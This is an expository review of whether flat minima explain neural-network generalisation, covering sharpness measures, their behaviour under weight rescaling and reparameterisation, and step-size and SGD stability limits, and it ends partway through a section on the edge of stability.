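# Flat minima and generalisation: what the shape of the loss near a solution explains, and what it cannot

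## The question and the argument from flat minima

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's parameters at which the network fits its training data well and continues to do so after small changes to the parameters. At a sharp minimum the fit may be just as good, but small changes make it much worse. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima should predict new data better. Researchers later used this idea to explain why deep learning works. They argued that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, tends to end at flat minima, and that flat minima generalise. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) treats this as a long-standing consensus in deep learning theory that recent work has unsettled.

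### Training and curvature

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as the pixel values of a picture, into an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, or weights: the adjustable numbers inside it, of which there may be thousands or many billions. Training starts from n examples, each an input x_i with its right answer y_i, and looks for parameters that make the training loss small:

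L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(x_i; θ), y_i)

Here ℓ measures how far the output on one example is from the right answer, and the sum runs over all n examples. Since the examples stay fixed, L depends only on the parameters. One can picture L as a landscape in which each point on the ground is a parameter setting and the height there is the training loss. This is an ordinary landscape when there are two parameters, but with a million parameters the ground has a million dimensions and the picture is only an aid.

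The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Each update replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses less compute per step by estimating the gradient from a small random batch, whose number of examples is the batch size. The estimate differs from the true gradient by a random amount called the gradient noise. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that doubling both the step size and the batch size while halving the number of steps often leaves the path of training nearly unchanged.

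A minimum is a point where the training loss is no higher than at any nearby point. If the network fits every training example exactly there, it is an interpolating minimum. The slope at a minimum is zero, so the shape of the loss around it depends on how the slope changes as one moves away. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes this change. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the curvature in that direction, so moving a small distance d along it raises the loss by about ½λd². Unless stated otherwise, sharpness means the largest eigenvalue, and flatness means low sharpness.

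A network with only two weights can illustrate all this. Let f(x) = w2·w1·x, with a single training point x = 1, y = 1, and let the loss be half the squared error, so that L = ½(w1·w2 − 1)². At w1 = w2 = 2 the loss is 4.5. One step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 brings both weights to 1.4 and the loss to about 0.46. The loss is zero wherever w1·w2 = 1, so the minima form a curve, the floor of a bent valley. At w1 = w2 = 1 the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 2 corresponds to the direction across the valley, in which both weights increase equally. Moving a distance of 0.1 in this direction adds about 0.01 to the loss, while moving the same distance along the floor, the direction with eigenvalue 0, adds only about 0.00001.

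Large networks resemble this toy example in at least two ways. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write that the Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. They also write that when the parameters far outnumber the data points, the minima form connected sets instead of isolated points.

### Why good generalisation needs explaining

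The aim of training a network is low error on new data from the same source as the training data. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, define this gap using the expected loss over the whole source of the data. No one can compute that expected loss, so researchers estimate it on a test set kept out of training. A network has over-fitted if it fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on other data.

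The classical explanation of why a model does not overfit rests on capacity, the range of labellings that a class of functions can fit. If the class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a function from it that fits a large sample is unlikely to have done so by luck. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theorem behind this. When capacity is finite and the sample is large enough, training error and true error are close for every function in the class at once, including the one that training returns.

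Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this account by training standard image classifiers once on the real data and once on a copy in which every label was drawn at random. In the second case there is nothing to learn, since the labels have no connection with the pictures. Most experiments used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and networks with between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. They also ran Inception V3, a much larger network, on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The figures below are percentages of images classified correctly without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout, the usual methods for reducing over-fitting.

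| Network and data | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

On random labels, test accuracy can be no better than guessing. Surprisingly, the networks still memorised tens of thousands of these labels, and more than a million on ImageNet, with the same step-size schedule and only a modest increase in training time. They also fitted images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and the test error rose steadily with that fraction towards 90%, the error rate of random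 guessing.

The small Inception network has the same architecture, size, optimiser and settings in both runs, yet the gap between its training and test accuracy is about 14 percentage points in one and about 90 in the other. Nothing the two runs share, including capacity, can explain this difference. Turning random cropping and weight decay back on to limit over-fitting does not make capacity an adequate explanation either. These measures raise the network's accuracy on the test images from 85.75% to 89.05%, which is useful but small compared with the accuracy it reaches without them.

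Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment rules out the possibility that SGD reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions the network can represent. If the functions within SGD's reach had low capacity, training error on random labels would have been high, and it was not. The classical theorems remain true, but their guarantee depends on a condition that these networks do not meet, and a network can generalise well without that guarantee.

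*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of test to newer systems. GPT-style language models trained on random sequences stored at most roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. The paper mentions a recent model of that size whose training text takes up some 7 terabytes, so that model cannot fit its data exactly. The argument from flat minima was developed for networks that can, mostly image classifiers, and the puzzle is clearest in those networks.

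For those networks, the puzzle is why training selects good settings from among all those that fit the real labels perfectly. Some of these settings predict badly, and one could find such a setting by training on the correctly labelled training images together with wrongly labelled test images. Ordinary training does not end at such a setting, so it must have some bias among the perfect fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues insist that anyone who identifies this bias must also explain why a bias of that kind should favour functions that predict well. Many proposals call the bias a preference for simplicity without giving that explanation.

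Linear models show how a training method can favour one solution without being designed to. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the input's features and there are more features than examples, so that infinitely many weight vectors fit. Every SGD update adds a multiple of some training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain a linear combination of training inputs, and when those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels. This is the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest weight vector. Zhang and colleagues also point out that curvature plays no part in this choice, because in a linear model the Hessian is the same at every solution that fits exactly. A neural network's output is not linear in its parameters, so curvature can differ between minima, which makes flatness a candidate for the missing bias.

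### The argument in four premises

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, reduce the explanation to two assumptions. The first is that minima that tolerate changes to their parameters generalise better. The second is that gradient descent is biased towards minima of large volume, which are the flat ones. The argument has four premises once we add two that are usually left unstated and describe the bias in terms of flatness instead of volume.

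1. Flatness is a well-defined property of a solution. Some measure of it ranks solutions in a way that does not hang on arbitrary choices about how to write the network down.
2. SGD prefers flat solutions. "Prefers" is shorthand: of the minima that fit the data, SGD ends at flat ones more often than at sharp ones, to a degree that may depend on its step size and batch size.
3. Flat solutions generalise better. Of two solutions with about the same training loss, the flatter one tends to have the lower error on new data.
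4. What happens near the solution is enough to explain why it generalises.

Most of the dispute has been over whether SGD tends to find flat solutions and whether flat solutions generalise. Evidence often bears on both questions. For example, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) reported that large batches lead to sharper minima and worse generalisation. But both claims are indefinite until we specify a measure of flatness. Even if both are true, flatness might not explain generalisation. Something about the data, for instance, might make certain solutions both flat and accurate, so that flatness would be a sign of good generalisation but not the reason for it. The premise about the neighbourhood of the solution is meant to rule this out.

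Theorists are cautious about how much of the argument has been established. Huang and Deng call the link between flatness and generalisation a widely discussed heuristic. Simon and colleagues think there is good evidence that optimisers steer training towards lower curvature, but they list why this sometimes improves generalisation as an open problem.

### What counts as a local analysis

In the last premise, an argument about a solution θ* counts as a local analysis if the only information it uses about the network and the data is the training loss and its derivatives within some small distance of θ*. Many local analyses use only the Hessian at θ*, which amounts to replacing the real landscape with a quadratic bowl or trough. An analysis of SGD may also use the step size, the batch size and the separate loss on each training example, since SGD works with a few examples at a time. A local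 analysis may not use the loss in other regions, the starting point of training or the path from it, the share of parameter space that other solutions occupy, or the network's outputs on inputs outside the training set.

If two networks have the same training loss on every example everywhere near their respective solutions, then by definition a local analysis must lead to the same conclusion about both, however much they differ otherwise.

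There are three things one might want such an analysis to settle, and they call for different amounts of information.

One question is which minima an optimiser will stay close to if it starts nearby. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) makes this precise by linearising the updates around the minimum. The minimum is linearly stable if, under these linearised updates, the expected loss never exceeds some fixed multiple of its starting value. This definition uses only information from the neighbourhood of the minimum.

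A network may have many minima at which training could stay, but a given run reaches only one of them, and which one depends partly on where the run starts. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) calls a minimum stable if, for every patch of minima around it, however small, the starting points from which SGD has some chance of converging into that patch fill a positive volume of parameter space. To get a criterion at the minimum itself that decides when this holds, the paper has to make extra assumptions about the minimum.

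Generalisation is how the trained network behaves on new inputs. The training loss depends only on inputs in the training set, so any argument from the shape of that loss to generalisation has to connect changes in the parameters to changes in the inputs. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) attempts such an argument, and it addresses why SGD finds flat minima as a separate question before turning to bounds on the generalisation error.

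*Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment that illustrates the difference between the three. Researchers trained a network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with full gradient descent until it had almost converged, then switched to SGD. The parameters left the neighbourhood of that minimum and eventually settled at another one with a slightly smaller test error. Stability explains the departure, because the first minimum was stable for gradient descent but unstable for SGD. That instability does not determine which other minimum the run would reach, or explain why the new one should do better on unseen pictures.

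## How flatness is measured, and why rescaling the weights changes it

### Four measures

The argument from flat minima depends on ranking solutions by flatness, which researchers have done in several ways. Two common measures use the Hessian H at the minimum θ*. Two others track how much the loss rises when a perturbation ε is added to the weights.

- The largest eigenvalue, λ_max(H), is the curvature in the steepest direction.
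- The trace, tr(H), is the sum of all the eigenvalues.
- The worst-case rise within a radius ρ is the maximum of L(θ* + ε) − L(θ*) over all ε of length at most ρ.
- The average rise under noise is the mean of L(θ* + ε) − L(θ*) when each component of ε is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

For small perturbations, these four measures reduce to two. The worst perturbation points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, so the worst-case rise in loss is about ½ρ²·λ_max(H). Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so the average rise is about ½σ²·tr(H).

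The largest eigenvalue and the trace can rank two minima in opposite orders. Suppose minimum A has one eigenvalue of 10 and 99 of zero, while minimum B has 100 eigenvalues of 1. A is ten times as sharp as B by largest eigenvalue, but only a tenth as sharp by trace. With ρ = σ = 0.1, the worst-case rise is 0.05 at A and 0.005 at B, but the average rise is 0.05 at A and 0.5 at B. The eigenvalues of trained networks are very unequal, so the choice of measure can matter.

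Second derivatives can also miss differences in flatness. If the loss is (w1·w2 − 1)⁴, they are zero at every minimum, so neither the largest eigenvalue nor the trace can distinguish one minimum from another, even though the loss rises faster around some than others. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) measures how fast the loss itself changes nearby and finds that only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are flat. How far a flat region extends also matters, and *Flat oceans* (2026) argues that local approximations give little guidance about this. It looks for directions in which the network's outputs on a given dataset barely change. In one ReLU network of width 64, the flat region extended about 300 times as far along those directions as along typical ones.

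### One function, many sharpnesses

In the two-weight model, whose loss is ½(w1·w2 − 1)², the second derivative is w2² with respect to w1 and w1² with respect to w2, and the mixed derivative is 2·w1·w2 − 1, which equals 1 at a minimum. The determinant of the Hessian is then w1²·w2² − 1 = 0. One eigenvalue must therefore be zero, and the other equals the trace:

sharpness = w1² + w2²

The minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x for every input, not just the training point x = 1, so they will make the same errors on any new data. Yet the second is far sharper by all four measures.

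| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst-case rise, radius 0.1 | 0.0107 | 0.5002 |
| Average rise, noise 0.1 | 0.0101 | 0.5001 |

Moving further along the valley increases the sharpness without limit, but it cannot go below 2, because w1² + w2² is smallest when the two weights are equal. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) extends this to chains of any number of single weights, and finds that each connected valley of minima has exactly one flattest point.

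*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that real networks have the same freedom. Its theorems concern ReLU networks, in which a hidden unit passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Multiplying the unit's input by a positive number α therefore multiplies its output by α. So if we multiply all the weights in one layer by α and divide all those in the next layer by α, the network still computes the same function.

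With one hidden layer, this rescaling divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's block by α². If either block has a positive diagonal entry, a suitable α can make that entry arbitrarily large, and the largest eigenvalue and the trace grow with it. For deeper networks, Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can push at least r − m eigenvalues above any chosen bound at once, where r is the rank of the Hessian and m is the number of weights in the smallest layer. So a definition of flatness that allows a few steep directions does not, in general, avoid the problem.

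The worst-case rise also fails, because we can shrink the first layer until its length is no more than ρ and enlarge the second layer to compensate. The neighbourhood of radius ρ then includes a setting where the first layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. In the two-weight model this happens at (0.1, 10), where a step of 0.1 sets w1 to zero and raises the loss from 0 to 0.5.

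Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness as the size of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, that region has infinite volume around every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, so this measure makes all such minima equally flat. For example, if the two layers have the same number of weights, rescaling maps a small box of low loss to infinitely many non-overlapping boxes of the same volume, all within the same region.

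For every ReLU solution that generalises well, then, there is another that generalises equally well and is arbitrarily sharp, so a high value of these measures cannot by itself imply poor generalisation. But the theorems show only that such solutions exist, not that training finds them. Whether gradient descent could stay at (10, 0.1), even if it started there, depends on its step size. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalise well tend to be flatter.

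Rescaling the layers of an ordinary ReLU network can lower the trace of the Hessian only so far, so it does not make every bad solution flat. Suppose the diagonal entries of the Hessian sum to a in the first layer and b in the second. Multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second's by α changes the trace to a/α² + b·α², which is at least 2√(ab) for every α when a and b are both positive.

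### Changing the coordinates

In another argument, Dinh and colleagues keep the network fixed and change the coordinates used to describe it. Any one-to-one change of variables θ = g(η) gives the same family of functions in new coordinates. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian H becomes JᵀHJ, where J is the matrix of first derivatives of g. Choosing g can therefore make a particular minimum sharper or flatter relative to others.

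In the two-weight model, let u = w1/10 and v = 10·w2. Since u·v = w1·w2, the loss is ½(u·v − 1)², which has the same form as before. This change of coordinates leaves both networks unchanged but reverses their sharpness ranking. The network with weights (10, 0.1) now has coordinates (1, 1) and sharpness 2, while the one with weights (1, 1) has coordinates (0.1, 10) and sharpness 100.01.

Some common ways of parameterising a network also make flattening easy. Weight normalisation writes a weight vector as w = s·v/‖v‖, where s sets its length and v its direction. Multiplying v by a positive number leaves w unchanged, but the larger the number, the less the loss responds to changes in v. Any solution, including one that predicts badly, can therefore look arbitrarily flat with respect to v.

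Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace this problem to a hidden assumption about distance. Curvature is a rise in loss per squared unit of distance, so it is undefined until we choose how to measure distance between parameter settings. A matrix G, called the metric, specifies this choice. For ordinary distance in the original weights, G is the identity matrix, so people leave it out of the formula. But a step of 0.1 in u is a step of 1 in w1, so ordinary distance in (u, v) differs from ordinary distance in the original weights.

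Their remedy is to measure sharpness from G⁻¹H and to transform G along with H. In the example, the original distance becomes a metric G with diagonal entries 100 and 0.01. At (u, v) = (1, 1) all four entries of H are 1, so the trace of G⁻¹H is 1/100 + 1/0.01 = 100.01, the same as in the original weights.

This answers the objection from coordinates but not the one from rescaling. In the original weights G is still the identity, so (1, 1) still has sharpness 2 and (10, 0.1) still has 100.01. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish the two problems and leave symmetries, such as rescaling, to future work. They also show that any positive-definite G gives consistent results, so consistency is no reason to prefer one G over another. In practice they choose G to match the optimiser. For plain gradient descent they use ordinary distance, and for Adam, a popular method that adapts the step for each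 weight, they use a metric built from the squares of past gradients. With these metrics, Adam finds much sharper minima than SGD.

### Measures that survive rescaling

Other replies build the size of the weights into the measure. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) keeps the worst-case rise in loss but limits each perturbation in proportion to the size of the weight it changes. In the simplest version of this adaptive sharpness, ε_i = |w_i|·δ_i, and δ rather than ε ranges over a ball of radius ρ. At any minimum of the two-weight model where both weights are positive, the perturbed product is (1 + δ1)(1 + δ2), which doesn't depend on the weights. With ρ = 0.1, the adaptive sharpness is 0.0107 at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and everywhere else on the curve. Kwon and colleagues prove that, in general, any rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged also leaves adaptive sharpness unchanged.

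The version they compute adds a small constant to each |w_i| for numerical stability, so perturbations keep a minimum size however small the weights become. Shrinking a layer far enough therefore still lets a permitted perturbation erase it, which is the old problem on a smaller scale. The theorem also covers only changes that multiply weights, not changes that add to them and still leave every prediction the same.

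Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, correct the Hessian directly. Their measure, a form of what researchers now call relative flatness, is

κ_l = ‖w_l‖² · λ_max(H_l)

where w_l contains the weights of layer l and H_l is the Hessian with respect to those weights alone. Confusingly, a low value means flat. Multiplying the layer by α multiplies ‖w_l‖² by α² and divides H_l by α², so κ_l stays the same. In the two-weight model it equals w1²·w2² = 1 for either layer, at every minimum. A version with the trace in place of λ_max has the same property.

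One can also rescale a single hidden unit by multiplying its incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α, which generally changes κ_l. Petzka and colleagues give a variant, computed unit by unit, that this rescaling also leaves unchanged. It is harder to say how κ still relates to curvature. In a linear model with squared loss, all solutions are equally curved and κ reduces to a constant times ‖w‖², the familiar penalty on large weights, so it ranks solutions by norm alone. If κ predicts generalisation in a neural network, that may be partly because of the norm.

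Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measure how unevenly a layer's curvature is distributed. They divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues and compute an entropy from the resulting fractions. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which cancels in the fractions. Any other change in overall size also cancels, so a layer with two eigenvalues of 1 gets the same score as one with two eigenvalues of 1,000, though the loss rises a thousand times as fast around the second. The measure is therefore some distance from the original idea of a flat minimum. The invariance also holds only layer by layer.

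Some proposals choose a metric that depends on the network's predictions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) uses the Fisher information matrix for G, which describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters. The paper defines Riemannian sharpness as tr(G⁻¹H). Because G depends on what the network computes, rescaling the weights or changing coordinates changes G in step with H, and the two changes cancel. Where G has an inverse, this answers both of Dinh and colleagues' arguments.

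In these networks, G usually has no inverse. Ahmed and colleagues assume that G is positive definite, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the Fisher matrix is singular when a network has more parameters than it needs. Moving along the valley floor of the two-weight model changes no prediction, so the length of that movement under G is zero. Squared-error loss creates another difficulty. If we treat the error as Gaussian noise and compute G on the training inputs, G equals H at every minimum that fits the data exactly. Dividing H by G then leaves only a count of the directions in which the predictions change. In the two-weight model that count is 1 everywhere, so the measure no longer reflects how steep any direction is.

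A common fix is to add a small damping constant c to the diagonal of G so that it can be inverted. In the two-weight model this gives s/(s + c), where s = w1² + w2², so the value again depends on the scale of the weights. Ahmed and colleagues use damping and keep only the diagonal of G in their experiments, and they acknowledge that the result is not exactly invariant. When they trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with three batch sizes, their measure was roughly 500 times the ordinary trace for each batch size, so it could have added little information about those runs beyond what the trace provided.

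They also derive a bound on the generalisation gap, which they take to show that flatter minima generalise better. But sharpness is in the denominator of their printed formula, so the bound gets smaller as sharpness increases. Their claimed link between flatness and generalisation depends on this bound, although their invariance result does not.

Invariance under rescaling is only a weak reason to prefer a measure, since the number of layers in a network is also invariant. An invariant measure avoids giving different scores to the same function, but experiments on trained networks are still needed to test whether it predicts generalisation.

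### A proxy that changes when the model does not

A measure can also lose its invariance when researchers replace it with something easier to compute. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a stand-in for the relative flatness of a classifier's last layer. That layer multiplies a feature vector h by a matrix W, which has one row per class, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities p. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every row of W leaves every prediction unchanged.

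For a single example, the exact measure is ‖h‖²·tr(WᵀPW), where P = diag(p) − ppᵀ. The matrix P cancels any component shared by all rows of W. The proxy is ‖W‖²·‖h‖²·(1 − ‖p‖²), where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. It is an upper bound on the exact measure, but it doesn't cancel the shared component. Suppose there are two classes, a single feature h = 1, and rows 1 and −1. The exact measure and the proxy both equal 0.42. Adding 10 to each row gives 11 and 9. The predictions and the exact measure don't change, but the proxy rises to 42.4.

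Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, had added this proxy to the training objective to test whether flatness causes generalisation in grokking, where a network memorises its training data long before it predicts well on new data. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, had used it to derive guarantees that small changes to an input cannot raise the loss much. Separately, Opazo finds that one of these guarantees mistakenly omits a first-order term. In a simple counterexample, the loss rises more than 210 times as much as the guarantee allows.

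To test whether the dependence on W affects training, Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with the same predictions. In one network of each pair, the rows of the last layer averaged to zero. In the other, adding the same vector to every row made the proxy 100 times as large. After a single training step with the proxy in the objective, the predictions differed in every pair. In five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the largest difference in a probability was at least 0.99. When Opazo subtracted the average row from W before computing the proxy, the paired networks still gave the same predictions after training, to within rounding error.

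The factor of 100 was deliberately extreme. In the same five classifiers, without any added shift, the proxy started only 10 to 12 per cent above its repaired value and moved closer to it during training. But a standard convention that sets one class's row to zero doubles the proxy on average. Even the repaired proxy was more than 100 times the exact measure in small networks trained on modular addition. Opazo therefore leaves open whether exact relative flatness is necessary for generalisation.

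### Whether a manufactured quantity can be a cause

Bennett goes much further in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026), arguing that curvature cannot cause anything because it can be created without changing what the network does. Changing a network's parameterisation can raise the curvature at any minimum a hundredfold without altering any prediction. Bennett proposes "weakness" instead, roughly the number of ways of going beyond the data that remain compatible with the learned function. Weakness depends on what the network does, so rescaling the weights cannot change it.

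The evidence for weakness is modest. Among 100 networks with the same architecture and training on MNIST, weakness had a correlation of 0.374 with generalisation. On Fashion-MNIST the correlation was 0.384. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.226 with generalisation on MNIST, which, taken at face value, means that sharper networks did somewhat worse, as the flat-minima account predicts. Bennett also reports that an accuracy advantage associated with batch size shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000, and concludes that flatness is a confounder. But networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST examples make few errors, which leaves little difference in accuracy for any cause to explain.

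Rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing the function, and the error on new data then stays the same. This does not rule out an effect of sharpness on generalisation, because the error stays the same whenever the function does, whatever else changes. Replacing the training data while keeping the learned function would also leave the error unchanged, yet training data affect generalisation by affecting which function the network learns. Curvature could work in the same way. Gradient descent operates on particular weights with a particular step size, and the curvature at those weights can influence where it ends up, even though other weights could give the same function.

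Low sharpness is also harder to produce by rescaling than high sharpness, at least in the original weights. Suppose the label in the two-weight model is c instead of 1. The minima then satisfy w1·w2 = c, the network computes f(x) = c·x, and the sharpness is at least 2|c|. A sharpness of 100 allows any slope between −50 and 50, whereas a sharpness of 2 allows only slopes between −1 and 1. A flat minimum therefore gives some information about the function, even though a sharp one gives very little. Weight normalisation can break this relation, so any claim about flatness has to specify the coordinates.

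Bennett is right that an explanation of generalisation has to involve the function the network computes. Measures that are invariant to rescaling suit that purpose, but they can miss differences that affect training. Adaptive sharpness has the same value at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), as it should if the aim is to predict errors on new data. Gradient descent can behave differently at the two points, and predicting that requires the ordinary sharpness, which is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second. In the argument from flat minima, "flat" describes both the minima SGD prefers and the minima that generalise. The argument works only if one measure can identify both, or if someone can prove a connection between the two.

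## Which minima gradient descent can stay at

### The limit set by the step size

Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½h·x², where x is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. The gradient is h·x, so one step of gradient descent takes x to (1 − ηh)·x. If ηh is below 1, the iterates approach the minimum from one side. If it is between 1 and 2, they jump from one side to the other but still close in. Above 2, each jump lands further away than the last. The iterates therefore stay near the minimum only if

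h ≤ 2/η

When there are many parameters, the component along each eigenvector of the Hessian evolves separately, with that eigenvector's eigenvalue in place of h, so the largest eigenvalue determines whether gradient descent converges. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the limit, 2/η, is about 22 and gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11 the limit is about 18, and the iterates diverge along the steep direction while converging along the shallow one. Standard momentum, which adds a fraction m of the previous step to each new one, raises the limit to (2 + 2m)/η.

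In the two-weight model, a step size of 0.5 gives a sharpness limit of 4. Gradient descent can stay at the minimum (1, 1), which has sharpness 2. The minimum (10, 0.1) gives the same function, but gradient descent can't stay there because its sharpness is 100.01, and each step multiplies a small error by about −49. If gradient descent starts from (10, 0.101), the error w1·w2 − 1 goes from 0.01 to −0.49, then to 24, then to about 2,360.

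This partly answers the objection from rescaling. Dinh and colleagues showed that every ReLU solution has arbitrarily sharp copies, but gradient descent with a given step size cannot stay at most of them. Changing the coordinates to u = w1/10 and v = 10·w2 reverses which of the two minima is sharper, but gradient descent on u and v is a different algorithm. It can stay at (w1, w2) = (10, 0.1) but not at (1, 1).

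The step size also limits which functions gradient descent can settle on. Since the minima for a label c have sharpness of at least 2|c|, gradient descent can stay at one only if |c| ≤ 1/η. With η = 0.5, it cannot settle on a slope of 3, however that slope is split between the two weights. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) proves a matching result for two-layer linear networks that learn a matrix. Gradient descent can begin to alternate between two points once η exceeds 1/σ₁, where σ₁ is the largest factor by which the target matrix stretches any input. Extra hidden units do not change this threshold.

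This answer is only partial because the limit depends on the step size. At η = 0.01 the limit is 200, so gradient descent can stay at (10, 0.1) after all. A solution below the limit may also predict badly, and we need a separate argument to establish how much a bound on sharpness implies about a network's error on new data.

### Curvature that differs between examples

An SGD step depends on the curvature of the loss on one batch, which may differ from the average curvature over the training set. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) showed that the stability of a minimum under SGD depends on both its sharpness and its non-uniformity, which is how much the curvature varies across training examples.

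One dimension is enough to see why. At an interpolating minimum, every example's loss has its minimum at the same point. Let a be the mean curvature over the n examples and s its standard deviation. A batch of B examples with mean curvature h_B multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh_B. Averaging the square of this factor over all batches shows that the mean squared distance does not grow if

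(1 − ηa)² + η²s²·(n − B)/(B(n − 1)) ≤ 1

The second term is η² times the variance of the batch curvature. It is zero when the batch is the whole training set, which leaves the condition for gradient descent. The step size affects both terms, but the batch size affects only the second, so the two settings are not interchangeable.

For example, two minima could each have two training examples and a mean curvature of 2. At the first, both examples have curvature 2. At the second, one has curvature 0 and the other 4. With a learning rate of η = 0.8, gradient descent can stay at a minimum with mean curvature up to 2.5, so it can stay at either. SGD with one example per batch can also stay at the first, because every step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.6. It leaves the second, because a step on the example with curvature 0 doesn't change the displacement and a step on the other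 multiplies it by −2.2.

This is how a run can leave a minimum when it switches from gradient descent to SGD, as in the FashionMNIST experiment described earlier. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* also reports measurements on a VGG-type convolutional network trained on the same images. The non-uniformity of the solutions SGD found was close to the predicted bound but stayed below it.

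Mean squared distance is a strict standard because a few unlucky runs can dominate it. With η = 1 and curvatures of 0.5 and 2.5, a step on the first example halves the distance and a step on the second multiplies it by −1.5, so the mean square grows by 25% per step. But a typical run draws the two examples about equally often, so its distance shrinks by a quarter every two steps. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* bases its criterion on this typical long-run growth rate and argues that a negative rate is the proper counterpart of the gradient descent condition.

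With many parameters, SGD can also face a limit on the trace of the Hessian, a different measure of flatness. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) uses a mean-square definition of linear stability and derives a bound of 2/η on the trace, whatever the number of parameters or examples. The case of squared error and batches of one shows where the trace comes from. At an interpolating minimum, the loss on example i then curves only along g_i, the gradient of the network's output on that example, with curvature ‖g_i‖². A step on that example moves the weights further from the minimum unless ‖g_i‖² ≤ 2/η. The trace of the full Hessian is the average of ‖g_i‖² over the examples.

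The previous section compared a minimum with one eigenvalue of 10 and a minimum with 100 eigenvalues of 1. At η = 0.1 the limit on the largest eigenvalue is 20, so gradient descent can stay at both. The second has a trace of 100, which exceeds the limit on the trace for SGD with batches of one, so SGD cannot stay there. As the batch grows towards the whole training set, this stricter limit relaxes to the one on the largest eigenvalue. The alignment of the examples' gradients also matters, because the trace equals the largest eigenvalue when they are all parallel. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, base their analysis of two-layer ReLU networks on a measure of this kind of similarity.

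### The edge of stability

A limit on sharpness does not determine how far below it training will end. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent at a fixed step size and measured the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, throughout. Their main example was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost continuously but never reached the limit of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

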